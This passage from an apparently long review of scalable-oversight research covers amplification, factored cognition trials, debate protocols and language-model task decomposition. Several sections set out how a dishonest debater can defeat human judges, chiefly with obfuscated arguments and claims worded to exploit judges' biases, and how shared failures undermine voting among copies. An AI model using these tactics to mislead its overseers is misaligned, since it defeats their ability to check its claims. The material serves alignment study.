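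They also disagreed about the size of the danger. Christiano thought it plausible that AI would cause less unendorsed change in people's values than recent centuries already had, through developments such as new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion. Dai expected superintelligent AI systems to carry most or all communication between people, and he expected this to have a greater effect than any earlier change in how people communicate. Christiano's comparison shows that unendorsed change is normal and gives some reason to hope that people can live with it. But most of those changes took generations, so people had time to argue about them and sometimes to reverse them.

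### The line between overseer and user

In his reply to Dai's posts, Christiano distinguished two roles for people in iterated amplification. The overseer provides examples of corrigible reasoning for the AI to learn from, and the user is the person the finished AI tries to help. Christiano agreed that the scheme has to deal with the overseer's weaknesses, partly through training and partly by using people in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses, but he considered the user's weaknesses "something else altogether".

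Christiano did not aim to prevent mistakes that people would also make without AI. Even someone secure against every attack may have to answer a moral question in a hurry and get it wrong. He said he wanted an AI that tries to help us in the way we want to be helped, and was not hoping for one that eliminates moral error. Dai replied that he was asking for something more modest, an AI as competent at morality and philosophy as it is at science and persuasion.

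The line also follows from the definition of an attack in *universality and security amplification*, which covers only inputs that make an agent stop cooperating. An input that makes a copy hide clause 22 fits this definition, but the owner isn't working for anyone. If a message changes what she wants, the assistant still cooperates with her, so nothing has failed by this definition.

The overseer and the user may have different interests. Christiano usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer would train a general question-answering system, and the finished agent would repeatedly query that system about how to be corrigible to the visitor. Dai objected that a visitor can't switch off or modify Google's AI, so "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" would be more accurate than "corrigible". The inductive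 argument had relied on corrigibility both inside amplification and in the finished agent. In the same discussion, Christiano said he still thought the idea suited the finished agent, but he was no longer as convinced that it was the right one for analysing what happens inside amplification.

A careful overseer could give users some protection. Shah hoped that highly trained supervisors would teach AI systems to consider whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether this would give the supervisors enough power to corrupt them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the idea.

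The user is more vulnerable to deliberate attacks than the AI is. In a discussion under *Control and security*, shortly before he published his security amplification proposal, Christiano said he would be satisfied with an AI that could withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computing power could produce. Dai doubted that even this was achievable. A red team may not be able to find every weakness, and the person judging its results may not recognize every disaster. But designers can build a better AI and a better red team as computers improve, while the user's mind stays the same, so each new generation of manipulators has a greater advantage over her.

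Christiano thought the user's problem mattered, but he ranked problems of this kind well below alignment. This was partly because he expected access to destructive technologies to be more dangerous, and he also thought his own skills were more useful elsewhere. He suggested research into what corrupts human values and more effort on AI systems that help people clarify what they want. He thought it could also help to change institutions or give more influence to unusually wise people. He added that the designers of a potentially manipulative technology might make a large difference by choosing good default settings. Dai replied that any corruption that happens before such protections are in place probably won't be undone.

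### Pictures that changed what people saw

Dai's comparison with adversarial examples implies that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can mislead people as well as machines. By 2024 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo had tested this for vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes their experiment.

The researchers first trained image classifiers to resist small alterations to pictures. They then altered pictures so that these classifiers' answers changed, and found that people's answers also changed when they saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The researchers measured an alteration by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these values, and allowed alterations of up to 30. Two different photographs from a standard collection typically differ by about 130. If each colour value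 runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference is about 388, and an alteration of 30 spread evenly would change each value by about 8 per cent of its range.

Random alterations of the same size did not change what people reported, so testing with random noise alone would have missed the weakness. Christiano wanted to avoid this kind of mistake by measuring security as the difficulty of finding an attack.

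The essay treats the result as encouraging for AI, because classifiers that share our mistakes probably see pictures more as we do. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that trained models would keep strange flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, while Christiano guessed that larger models with enough training against altered inputs would probably become robust. The experiment somewhat supports Christiano's guess. The result is less encouraging for the people looking at the pictures. The alterations worked on them because the classifiers had become more like them. If the same is true of other kinds of judgement, a model that understands its user better will also be better at predicting what misleads her.

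Misreading something at a glance is still very different from having a corrupted value. The supply contract could affect its owner in at least four ways, each requiring separate evidence.

| What changes | Example | What an experiment would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | She sees "limited" in clause 22 where the page reads "unlimited" | People report seeing something else when the input is altered |
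| A verdict | She reads the clause correctly but accepts a false summary of it | People approve more wrong answers, judged against a known right one |
| An opinion | She comes to believe that suppliers rarely enforce such clauses | Beliefs move further than in a comparison group |
| A value | She comes to care more about growth than about the company's survival | The new preference remains after she has learned all the relevant facts |

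Gaziv and colleagues demonstrated the first of these for pictures that people saw for less than a second. The owner can reread clause 22 as often as she likes and ask someone else to read it aloud, so the result is weak evidence about whether anyone could make her misread it. The study didn't test the other three.

The last row also doesn't establish corruption, because people often change their values for reasons they accept. Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding after agreeing to experience it, which looks more like learning. To tell corruption from learning, researchers would have to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, then compare their answers with what changed them. They would also have to follow the same people for months, since Dai's most worrying cases build up slowly. Historical examples such as cults show that people can come to hold values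 their earlier selves would have rejected, but not how much of the change came from manipulation or whether an AI would be better at causing it.

It would also be difficult to repair human values the way researchers repaired the classifiers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that training against altered inputs requires a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct answer for every input. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. When the target is human values, the attacker may be a superintelligence that can change almost anything, and the correct answers have to come from people. If those people misjudge some situations, the training will teach the model their mistakes.

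## Human trials and hidden flaws in long arguments, 2018 to 2026

Starting in 2018, Ought ran the kind of trials Christiano had suggested in 2016, with people acting as the workers. It called the approach factored cognition: solving a problem by dividing it into parts that people can handle without knowing about the whole. The 2018 trials tested only competence. In 2019 and 2020, some participants also argued for answers they knew were false.

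### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers took turns at 40 mathematical programming puzzles (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). The first player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then left both to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle. The relay players spent 48 hours in total and solved four puzzles.

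The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. A mistake in a single line of code remained to the end because a ten-minute turn was too short to find it. One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

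Solving only four of 40 puzzles is weaker evidence against splitting up work than it seems. The players spent 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person might have needed that long. Fifteen of the puzzles had chains of five players or fewer, and some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Every player could also read the whole puzzle, so the trial tested how well people hand over work more than how well they solve isolated parts.

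### Ninety seconds each

A second set of trials used a tree of questions, as Christiano's scheme does. Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations. In most sessions, the groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and each person had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it further.

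One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The organizers thought the time limit had made the work frantic, and planned to limit how many characters each person could read and write instead. They were confident that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part of factored cognition. They tentatively concluded that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

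Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, got a more definite result that year with software that stores and reuses people's answers. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny language that can express any computation. After he answered the questions for two small expressions, the software could evaluate every other expression without him, including ones that never finish. This supports Eric Langlois's premise that such a group can run arbitrary programs, but not his further worry that one of those programs could take over the group's answer.

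### An expert who wants to deceive

In March 2019 the trials changed from producing answers to choosing between them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons: even moderately interesting tasks had needed enormous trees, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a model that can't imitate people exactly needs to be trained with a score for how good each answer is. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes the new method, factored evaluation, as effectively the same as amplification that uses reinforcement learning for the distillation step.

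In a typical trial, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album without reading the review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge decided between those answers in the same way, until some judge could choose without asking more questions. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review and where those quotations came from.

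This was a test of deliberate deception, similar to the one Liam Donovan had proposed in the discussion about corrigibility. By October 2019 more than 60 people were working on the trials, for a total of over 150 hours a week, but Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Repeated play did not produce good ways of questioning the experts. Skilled judges still made careless mistakes, so the organizers began giving the same question to several people and holding a vote. In one tree, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

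The organizers keep the trees small by letting the two experts agree on the most interesting branch, follow only that one, and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work, but the honest expert has to know where the other side's case is weakest.

These judges were also much less restricted than a low-bandwidth overseer. At roughly one bit per letter, 650 characters carry about 650 bits, whereas a message from Christiano's larger set of 10³⁰ messages carries at most 100 bits. The difficulties therefore arose even with questions longer than Christiano's security argument allows.

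### Film reviews, one step at a time

The next trial, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (William Saunders and colleagues, Ought, 2020), used a simpler task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert argued for the claim either way, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

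Each judge saw a single step and estimated either how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. The table shows the results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. The last row omits two arguments that had too few judgements.

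| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, which inflates the figures. For the last row, they took almost the lowest estimate that any judge had given for a step and rejected the argument if that estimate was below 23 per cent. Under a less extreme rule, nine of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed, so only 57 per cent of the verdicts were correct. The results also don't show a clear benefit from adding subclaims.

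The best rule gave one sceptical judge nearly a veto. It worked better than taking the median estimate because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. Reliability amplification relies on the majority being right, but here the majority leaned towards believing the deceptive expert.

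Judges accepted nine false claims, mostly for two reasons. In eight cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight cases individual steps were too complicated. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting the words "kids" and "brats" from a review. Other remarks in the review showed that the characters were in their twenties and that one was a college graduate. But the review was long and these remarks were scattered across it. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters in reply, and so could know that the claim was false but be unable to show it.

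Judges rejected true claims mainly because the evidence was indirect. For example, a critic may convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without expressing it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts, such as choosing an ambiguous claim, contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

This trial was only a mild test of deception. Ought's staff wrote the false claims, picked ones that suited short arguments, and did not search for the argument most likely to succeed. Even at the best setting, one false claim in 25 passed. If that rate held, a lawyer who could try 50 different false claims would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

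Other researchers also got discouraging results with arguments from both sides. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested people who had limited access to a passage and read one argument for each of two answers, followed by counter-arguments. The debate did not make them more accurate. Earlier work had found the same when each side gave only one argument.

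### What companies already show

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have needed these trials, because companies split up mental work every day and are usually bad at it. He had heard from a relay player that the notes were mostly useless and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. He called his post deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view.

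One of his examples closely resembles the supply contract. A business owner who knows what she wants but not the law works with a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a contract law expert. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, but he saw no good general solution. An engineer who agreed with him described projects on which ten people had to keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The engineer said that replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would have ruined the projects.

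Wentworth thought good intentions wouldn't solve this problem, because most people in bureaucracies are already honestly trying to help. He also expected an HCH tree to develop something like Charlie Steiner's self-spreading patterns, in which a copy far down the tree ignores its question and sends up an urgent warning that every copy above passes on, whether or not the warning is true.

Wei Dai replied that economic theories of why organizations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Even honest colleagues find it hard to tell whose contribution helped.

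Rohin Shah gave the strongest reply. In a company, every new employee has to learn how the others work, so the total time spent learning an elaborate procedure grows with the company. An AI system can learn the procedure once and use it in every copy. If learning it takes 1,000 hours, 1,000 employees need a million hours, while 1,000 copies of a model need only 1,000 in total. Wentworth agreed, but thought that anyone who relied on this point should make it central to their proposals and test it on people soon. Before anyone played the relay game, Shah had also predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in the relay as it would take him alone, so the poor results are no reason for him to change his mind.

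Shah's reply weakens the comparison with companies as an argument about capability. It helps less with security, because any gap in the shared procedure is present in every copy, including the mistakes in splitting that Dai worried about.

### One false step in a thousand

Debate gives the copies an opponent who looks for such gaps. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The questions involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

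They could not stop a tactic now called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. They didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no such clue.

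A dishonest debater can build an argument of this kind without knowing much about the subject. Suppose the supplier's lawyer wants to defend the false claim that the company will never owe more than $50,000:

1. The lawyer picks a subclaim that is probably true if the claim is true, and has about an even chance of being true if the claim is false.
2. The argument now has two parts, that the subclaim is true and that the claim follows from it. At least one part is false, but neither side knows which.
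3. The lawyer splits each part in the same way, and repeats this ten times. The result is 1,024 small steps. In the simplest case, exactly one of them is false.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, but nobody has any idea which, the right estimate is that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound. All the estimates are accurate, yet the conclusion is certainly wrong. A judge who accepted any argument whose weakest step looked sound would accept this one, while one who multiplied the estimates as if the steps were independent would give the conclusion a 37 per cent chance of being right.

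An honest argument can look exactly the same, since it may also have 1,000 steps, and the dishonest debater can insist that one of them is false without being able to say which. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely and starts checking steps at random.

| Steps checked, all sound | Chance of having missed a false step, if there is one | Chance that the argument is honest |
|---|---|---|
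| 10 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 10% | 90.9% |

The judge has to check most of the argument to learn much, and then there is little reason to hold a debate. The judge also has to be almost perfect, because someone who wrongly rejects one true step in 100 will reject about ten steps of the honest argument. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

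Obfuscated arguments combine compounding error with deliberate attack. If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was false. The lawyer needs no more false steps than chance would produce, but arranges the argument so that the conclusion is always wrong.

Neither of Christiano's two fixes addresses this. If ten copies vote on a step, all ten reasonably report that it is probably sound. Meta-execution doesn't help either, because the steps don't harm the workers who read them, and the workers are still trying to help.

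The company's adviser may know the lawyer's claim is false from having seen many contracts, but this experience doesn't point to a particular step in the lawyer's argument. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can justify 90 per cent confidence far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They had hoped debaters would use their expertise to find the right branch of an enormous argument. If debaters can't do this, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to find a single flaw in, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

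The result that debate lets a judge with limited time supervise every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. They thought this problem might be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as debate.

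Their evidence that people can construct such arguments is good. As far as they could tell, it was possible for every physics question they had studied. But a collection of examples can't show how often a trained model would discover the tactic or how often a judge would fall for it.

### Debates an honest side can afford

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which limits the judge's work and lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who has vastly more. If people could in principle settle a question through a million small steps, one debater presents the results, the other repeats the calculation and points to the first wrong step, and the judge checks that step.

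The guarantee holds only if the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. An AI may find an answer through a short calculation that people can't judge, while the version they could judge is far too long to produce. The debaters then have to use the short calculation to decide which parts of the long one to explore, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

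In June 2025 the same three researchers published a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false step. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next and wins points by correctly predicting whether the estimate was too high or too low.

If the lawyer is the prover and splits the false claim about the $50,000 into two parts, the estimator can assign each part a 50 per cent probability. The lawyer doesn't know which part is false either, so guessing whether each probability is too high or too low earns nothing on average. The researchers proved that an estimator with computing power similar to the prover's can always find probabilities that leave a lying prover with a reward close to zero.

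An honest prover can be sure of a reward only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim. Suppose the company has three independent pieces of evidence that its losses are limited, and any two would be enough. If each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the conclusion is 97.2 per cent likely. If the estimator lowers each figure to 85 per cent, the conclusion is still 93.9 per cent likely. But in a chain of 1,000 true steps, lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the conclusion's probability from 100 to 37 per cent, so an estimator could deny the conclusion while being almost right about every step.

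The researchers used a construction based on von Neumann's majority votes to show that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. No one knows whether most important questions have such evidence, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

The scoring also becomes extreme, because later rounds must count for more than all the earlier ones combined. The stakes must grow each round by a factor of at least one divided by the error the argument can tolerate. If the argument tolerates errors of 5 per cent, the minimum factor is 20, which multiplies the stakes about ten trillion times over ten rounds. The researchers acknowledged that using the protocol exactly as written might be too restrictive for training.

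Even when an argument is unstable, a prover gains nothing by lying, so safety doesn't depend on stability. An honest prover may gain nothing either, though. Safety requires the prover and the estimator to have similar abilities. Irving said that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report. One can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but in the contract example the group may then reject both the lawyer's false argument and an honest adviser's argument that depends on a long chain of steps.

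She wanted further experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to require very high reliability. Many earlier trials had tested only whether debate beat some simpler method by a statistically significant margin. That requires many cases, so each has to be cheap and shallow. In the same discussion, one participant suggested a debate over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with a judge who can't see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could then offer a different, valid proof, and the judge would have to consider which one a textbook would naturally use.

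### When people are wrong in the same way

All these protocols eventually rely on a person's answer to a simple question. A reader of the 2025 proposal asked what would happen if people always judged pleasant-sounding claims probable and unpleasant ones improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to make the person's answers contradict one another. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with the person or for being inconsistent.

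Irving answered by separating two questions about debate and amplification, which are both shortcuts for a huge computation in which people would answer every question in the tree. The first is whether that full computation would be safe even with some changes to its answers, and the second is whether training produces the result of such a computation. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may be unsafe, and even a perfect shortcut would then reach the same bad result. In 2025 Irving proposed looking for protocols that can withstand some kinds of systematic error, so that less depends on the people answering.

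How much error a protocol can withstand depends on whether the errors are random or chosen by an adversary. In the reliability amplification example, ten levels of voting among groups of three reduce 59,049 answers to one. If the wrong answers fall at random, voting reduces the error rate whenever fewer than half of the answers are wrong. But an adversary who chooses which answers are wrong can make the final answer wrong by controlling two of the three votes at each level, which takes only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, wrong answers, 1.7 per cent of the total. With 20 levels, 0.03 per cent is enough.

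A protocol can therefore tolerate many more errors if neither debater can steer the discussion towards them. For example, it might draw the questions for the human judge at random from a large set instead of letting a debater choose them. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of the set, the chance of drawing one of those questions is only 1 in 100, even if an adversary knows exactly which ones they are.

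Christiano wanted security amplification to make misleading questions harder to find. Irving would instead accept that people are wrong about some questions and try to keep those errors from deciding the result, so nobody would have to show that 10⁸ messages contain no attack. Irving's approach still requires the errors to be limited in number, or at least in kind. A person who misjudges one wording in 100 may meet that requirement, but an overseer who believes that luck evens out will be wrong about every question that depends on that belief, however the protocol selects the questions.

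## Language models in place of the human copies, 2021 to 2026

In Ought's trials people played the copies, so every answer took someone's time. Developers now often give this role to a language model, splitting a task among many separate calls. Each call is one run of the model on one piece of text, with no memory of the other calls. Because calls are inexpensive and easy to repeat, researchers can measure both of the problems Christiano described in 2016, random failures and inputs that mislead every copy.

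Most of these systems implement only half of iterated amplification. Their builders split the task and combine the answers, but they don't train a new model on the results and repeat the process. The experiments therefore test a single step of amplification, and the effects of many rounds remain mostly unmeasured.

### Summaries of summaries

One early experiment came closer to the full scheme. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model summarized every piece. It then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three more levels.

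People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They didn't have to read whole books, which would have taken more than 12 hours per book. Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification in which a program always splits the task in the same way. They left out the final distillation, which would have trained a model to summarize a whole book without splitting it.

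People who had read the books then rated summaries of 40 popular titles from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but the model's average score was well below the human average. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the smaller tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level of summary to the next. A fact has to survive four rounds of summarizing to appear in the final summary. If it is kept correctly 90 per cent of the time in each round, it will be correct in the final summary about 66 per cent of the time.

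Training could not remove these errors reliably, because the people who judged a summary compared it only with the text directly beneath it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A summary one level up that repeats the proposal matches the text beneath it, so it deserves a high score. The error required no lapse by a copy and no attack on the system, because the split removed information the model needed, as it did for the worker who saw "répond" without "de". Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original text might have helped, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

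Moving the points where the program cut the text also changed the final summary significantly, even with the model's own randomness switched off. Comparing summaries based on different cuts would therefore be an easy way to look for the splitting mistakes that worried Dai. It would not help with a resentment that builds up through dozens of details, if each is too minor for any chapter summary to include.

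Training on the upper levels brought no clear improvement, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries beneath it were incoherent, so errors at lower levels weakened the training signal. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out chance or a programming bug. If lower-level errors were the cause, that is a problem for amplification, because in every round the overseer judges answers with help from the previous assistant.

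### A million steps without a mistake

Errors don't have to build up like this if the system corrects each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

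Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call made one move. The model received the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

For every step, the software collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that all s steps come out right is

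(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table shows what this gives for an error rate of one in 1,000, about what the researchers measured for short answers.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Such answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it clearly reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting can choose the wrong answer at those steps. Meyerson and colleagues had first tried repairing badly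 formatted answers, which left more of these double errors. A formatting mistake was often a sign that the reasoning was wrong too.

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The formula gives slightly more than three valid votes per step, or about 3.15 million in all. The total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s, only a little faster than the number of steps, s, because the required lead grows slowly. At the same error rate, a lead of four votes would give a billion-step task the same 99.9 per cent chance of success.

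The method depends on splitting the task into small steps. If every call had to make 1,000 moves and got each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right. The software would have to collect an enormous number of answers before any two matched.

Votes are harder to count in Christiano's ballot, because two good advisers may recommend different things. In this puzzle, the strategy allows only one move at each step, so all correct answers for a step are identical and a program can count them. The researchers also knew every correct answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the lead before the full run. In the supply contract, "What is the monthly fee on page 7?" has one correct answer, but "Is this risk acceptable?" does not.

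Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that they had supplied the plan themselves and so tested only whether the model could carry it out. In a smaller experiment, some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This experiment is closer to amplification because the model splits the problem itself, but the final answers are still easy to compare.

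They also suggested that narrow tasks would make AI safer, because each call sees little, can do little and has few chances to collude with others. That is plausible if the danger comes from a single misbehaving call. However, their experiment supports Langlois's premise that workers can carry out a long program while each sees only one step. The million calls would have followed a harmful strategy just as accurately if each step had looked as harmless as moving a disk.

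### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it can complete tasks of about ln s / ln p steps with a success rate of s. At 99 per cent accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. They then tested whether accuracy stays constant during a long task.

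In one experiment, models received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they were given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on.

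This could have happened because the conversation got longer or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns and controlled how many of the totals in it were wrong. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was flawless, but they made more errors when it contained errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues called the effect self-conditioning and explained that language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, which after a record full of mistakes can mean making another one.

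Even a modest effect of this kind adds up over many steps. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 10 per cent chance at each step after that. Over 100 steps it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. A test of only the first few steps would not reveal the difference.

Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting older turns also helped, and was possible because only the latest total mattered. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful, because the checks took up space and introduced new mistakes.

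The million-step system used an extreme version of deletion, giving each call only the previous move and the current position. Workers in meta-execution would also see only a few messages at a time, so the short messages that Christiano wanted for security may improve reliability as well. But they don't remove errors already in what a worker receives, so if one call passes on a wrong position, the next call starts from it.

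Sinha and colleagues had copies of a model vote on the total at each turn, but this brought only a marginal gain, much less than voting did in the Towers of Hanoi. One likely reason is that the copies all read the same record, including its mistakes. Another is that the model couldn't do some sums without writing out the steps, however many times it was asked. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could add no more than six numbers in one turn when they answered directly. GPT-5, which reasoned first, could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

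Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of failed runs from more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20 per cent of the failures in one collection, 33 per cent in another and 48 per cent in a third. These figures are rough because deciding which steps are mistakes is subjective, but they suggest that the effect occurs outside the adding task. It may matter less for newer models that reason before they act.

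### When the voters share a weakness

In the million-step experiment, step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disk 14 with ten smaller disks on it. Some answers treated the first number in the list as the top disk and moved disk 13 directly onto disk 14, which was illegal. By luck, these answers described the resulting position in two different ways, so the software counted them as separate candidates and split the votes for the same illegal move. The correct answer won, and further sampling increased its lead.

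Random lapses don't produce the same wrong answer repeatedly like this. To see how much shared failures matter, suppose each copy fails on 1 per cent of questions. Some of these failures come from questions that mislead every copy, and the rest are independent. A majority vote then fails at the following rates.

| Share of each copy's failures that all copies have in common | One copy | Three votes | Seven votes |
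|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, reliability amplification cannot reduce the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, however many copies vote. That is at most a tenfold improvement on a single copy. The earlier example of alternating the two kinds of amplification could make progress because each vote made the group 100 times more reliable. With a factor of ten, the two sides of Christiano's condition are equal, and no schedule can improve both capability and reliability. A second vote barely helps, because nearly all the failures left after the first are shared.

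A long task needs the copies' errors to be even more independent. If one step in 100,000 misleads most copies, a task of a million steps contains about ten such steps and will almost certainly fail. Meyerson and colleagues found only one very difficult step in their task, whose steps were all very similar. They suggested rewording the question for different voters, which is close to Christiano's proposal that workers choose their words partly at random. Rewording might have prevented the mistake about disk 14, but it would not help with a mistaken belief that the model applies however the question is worded.

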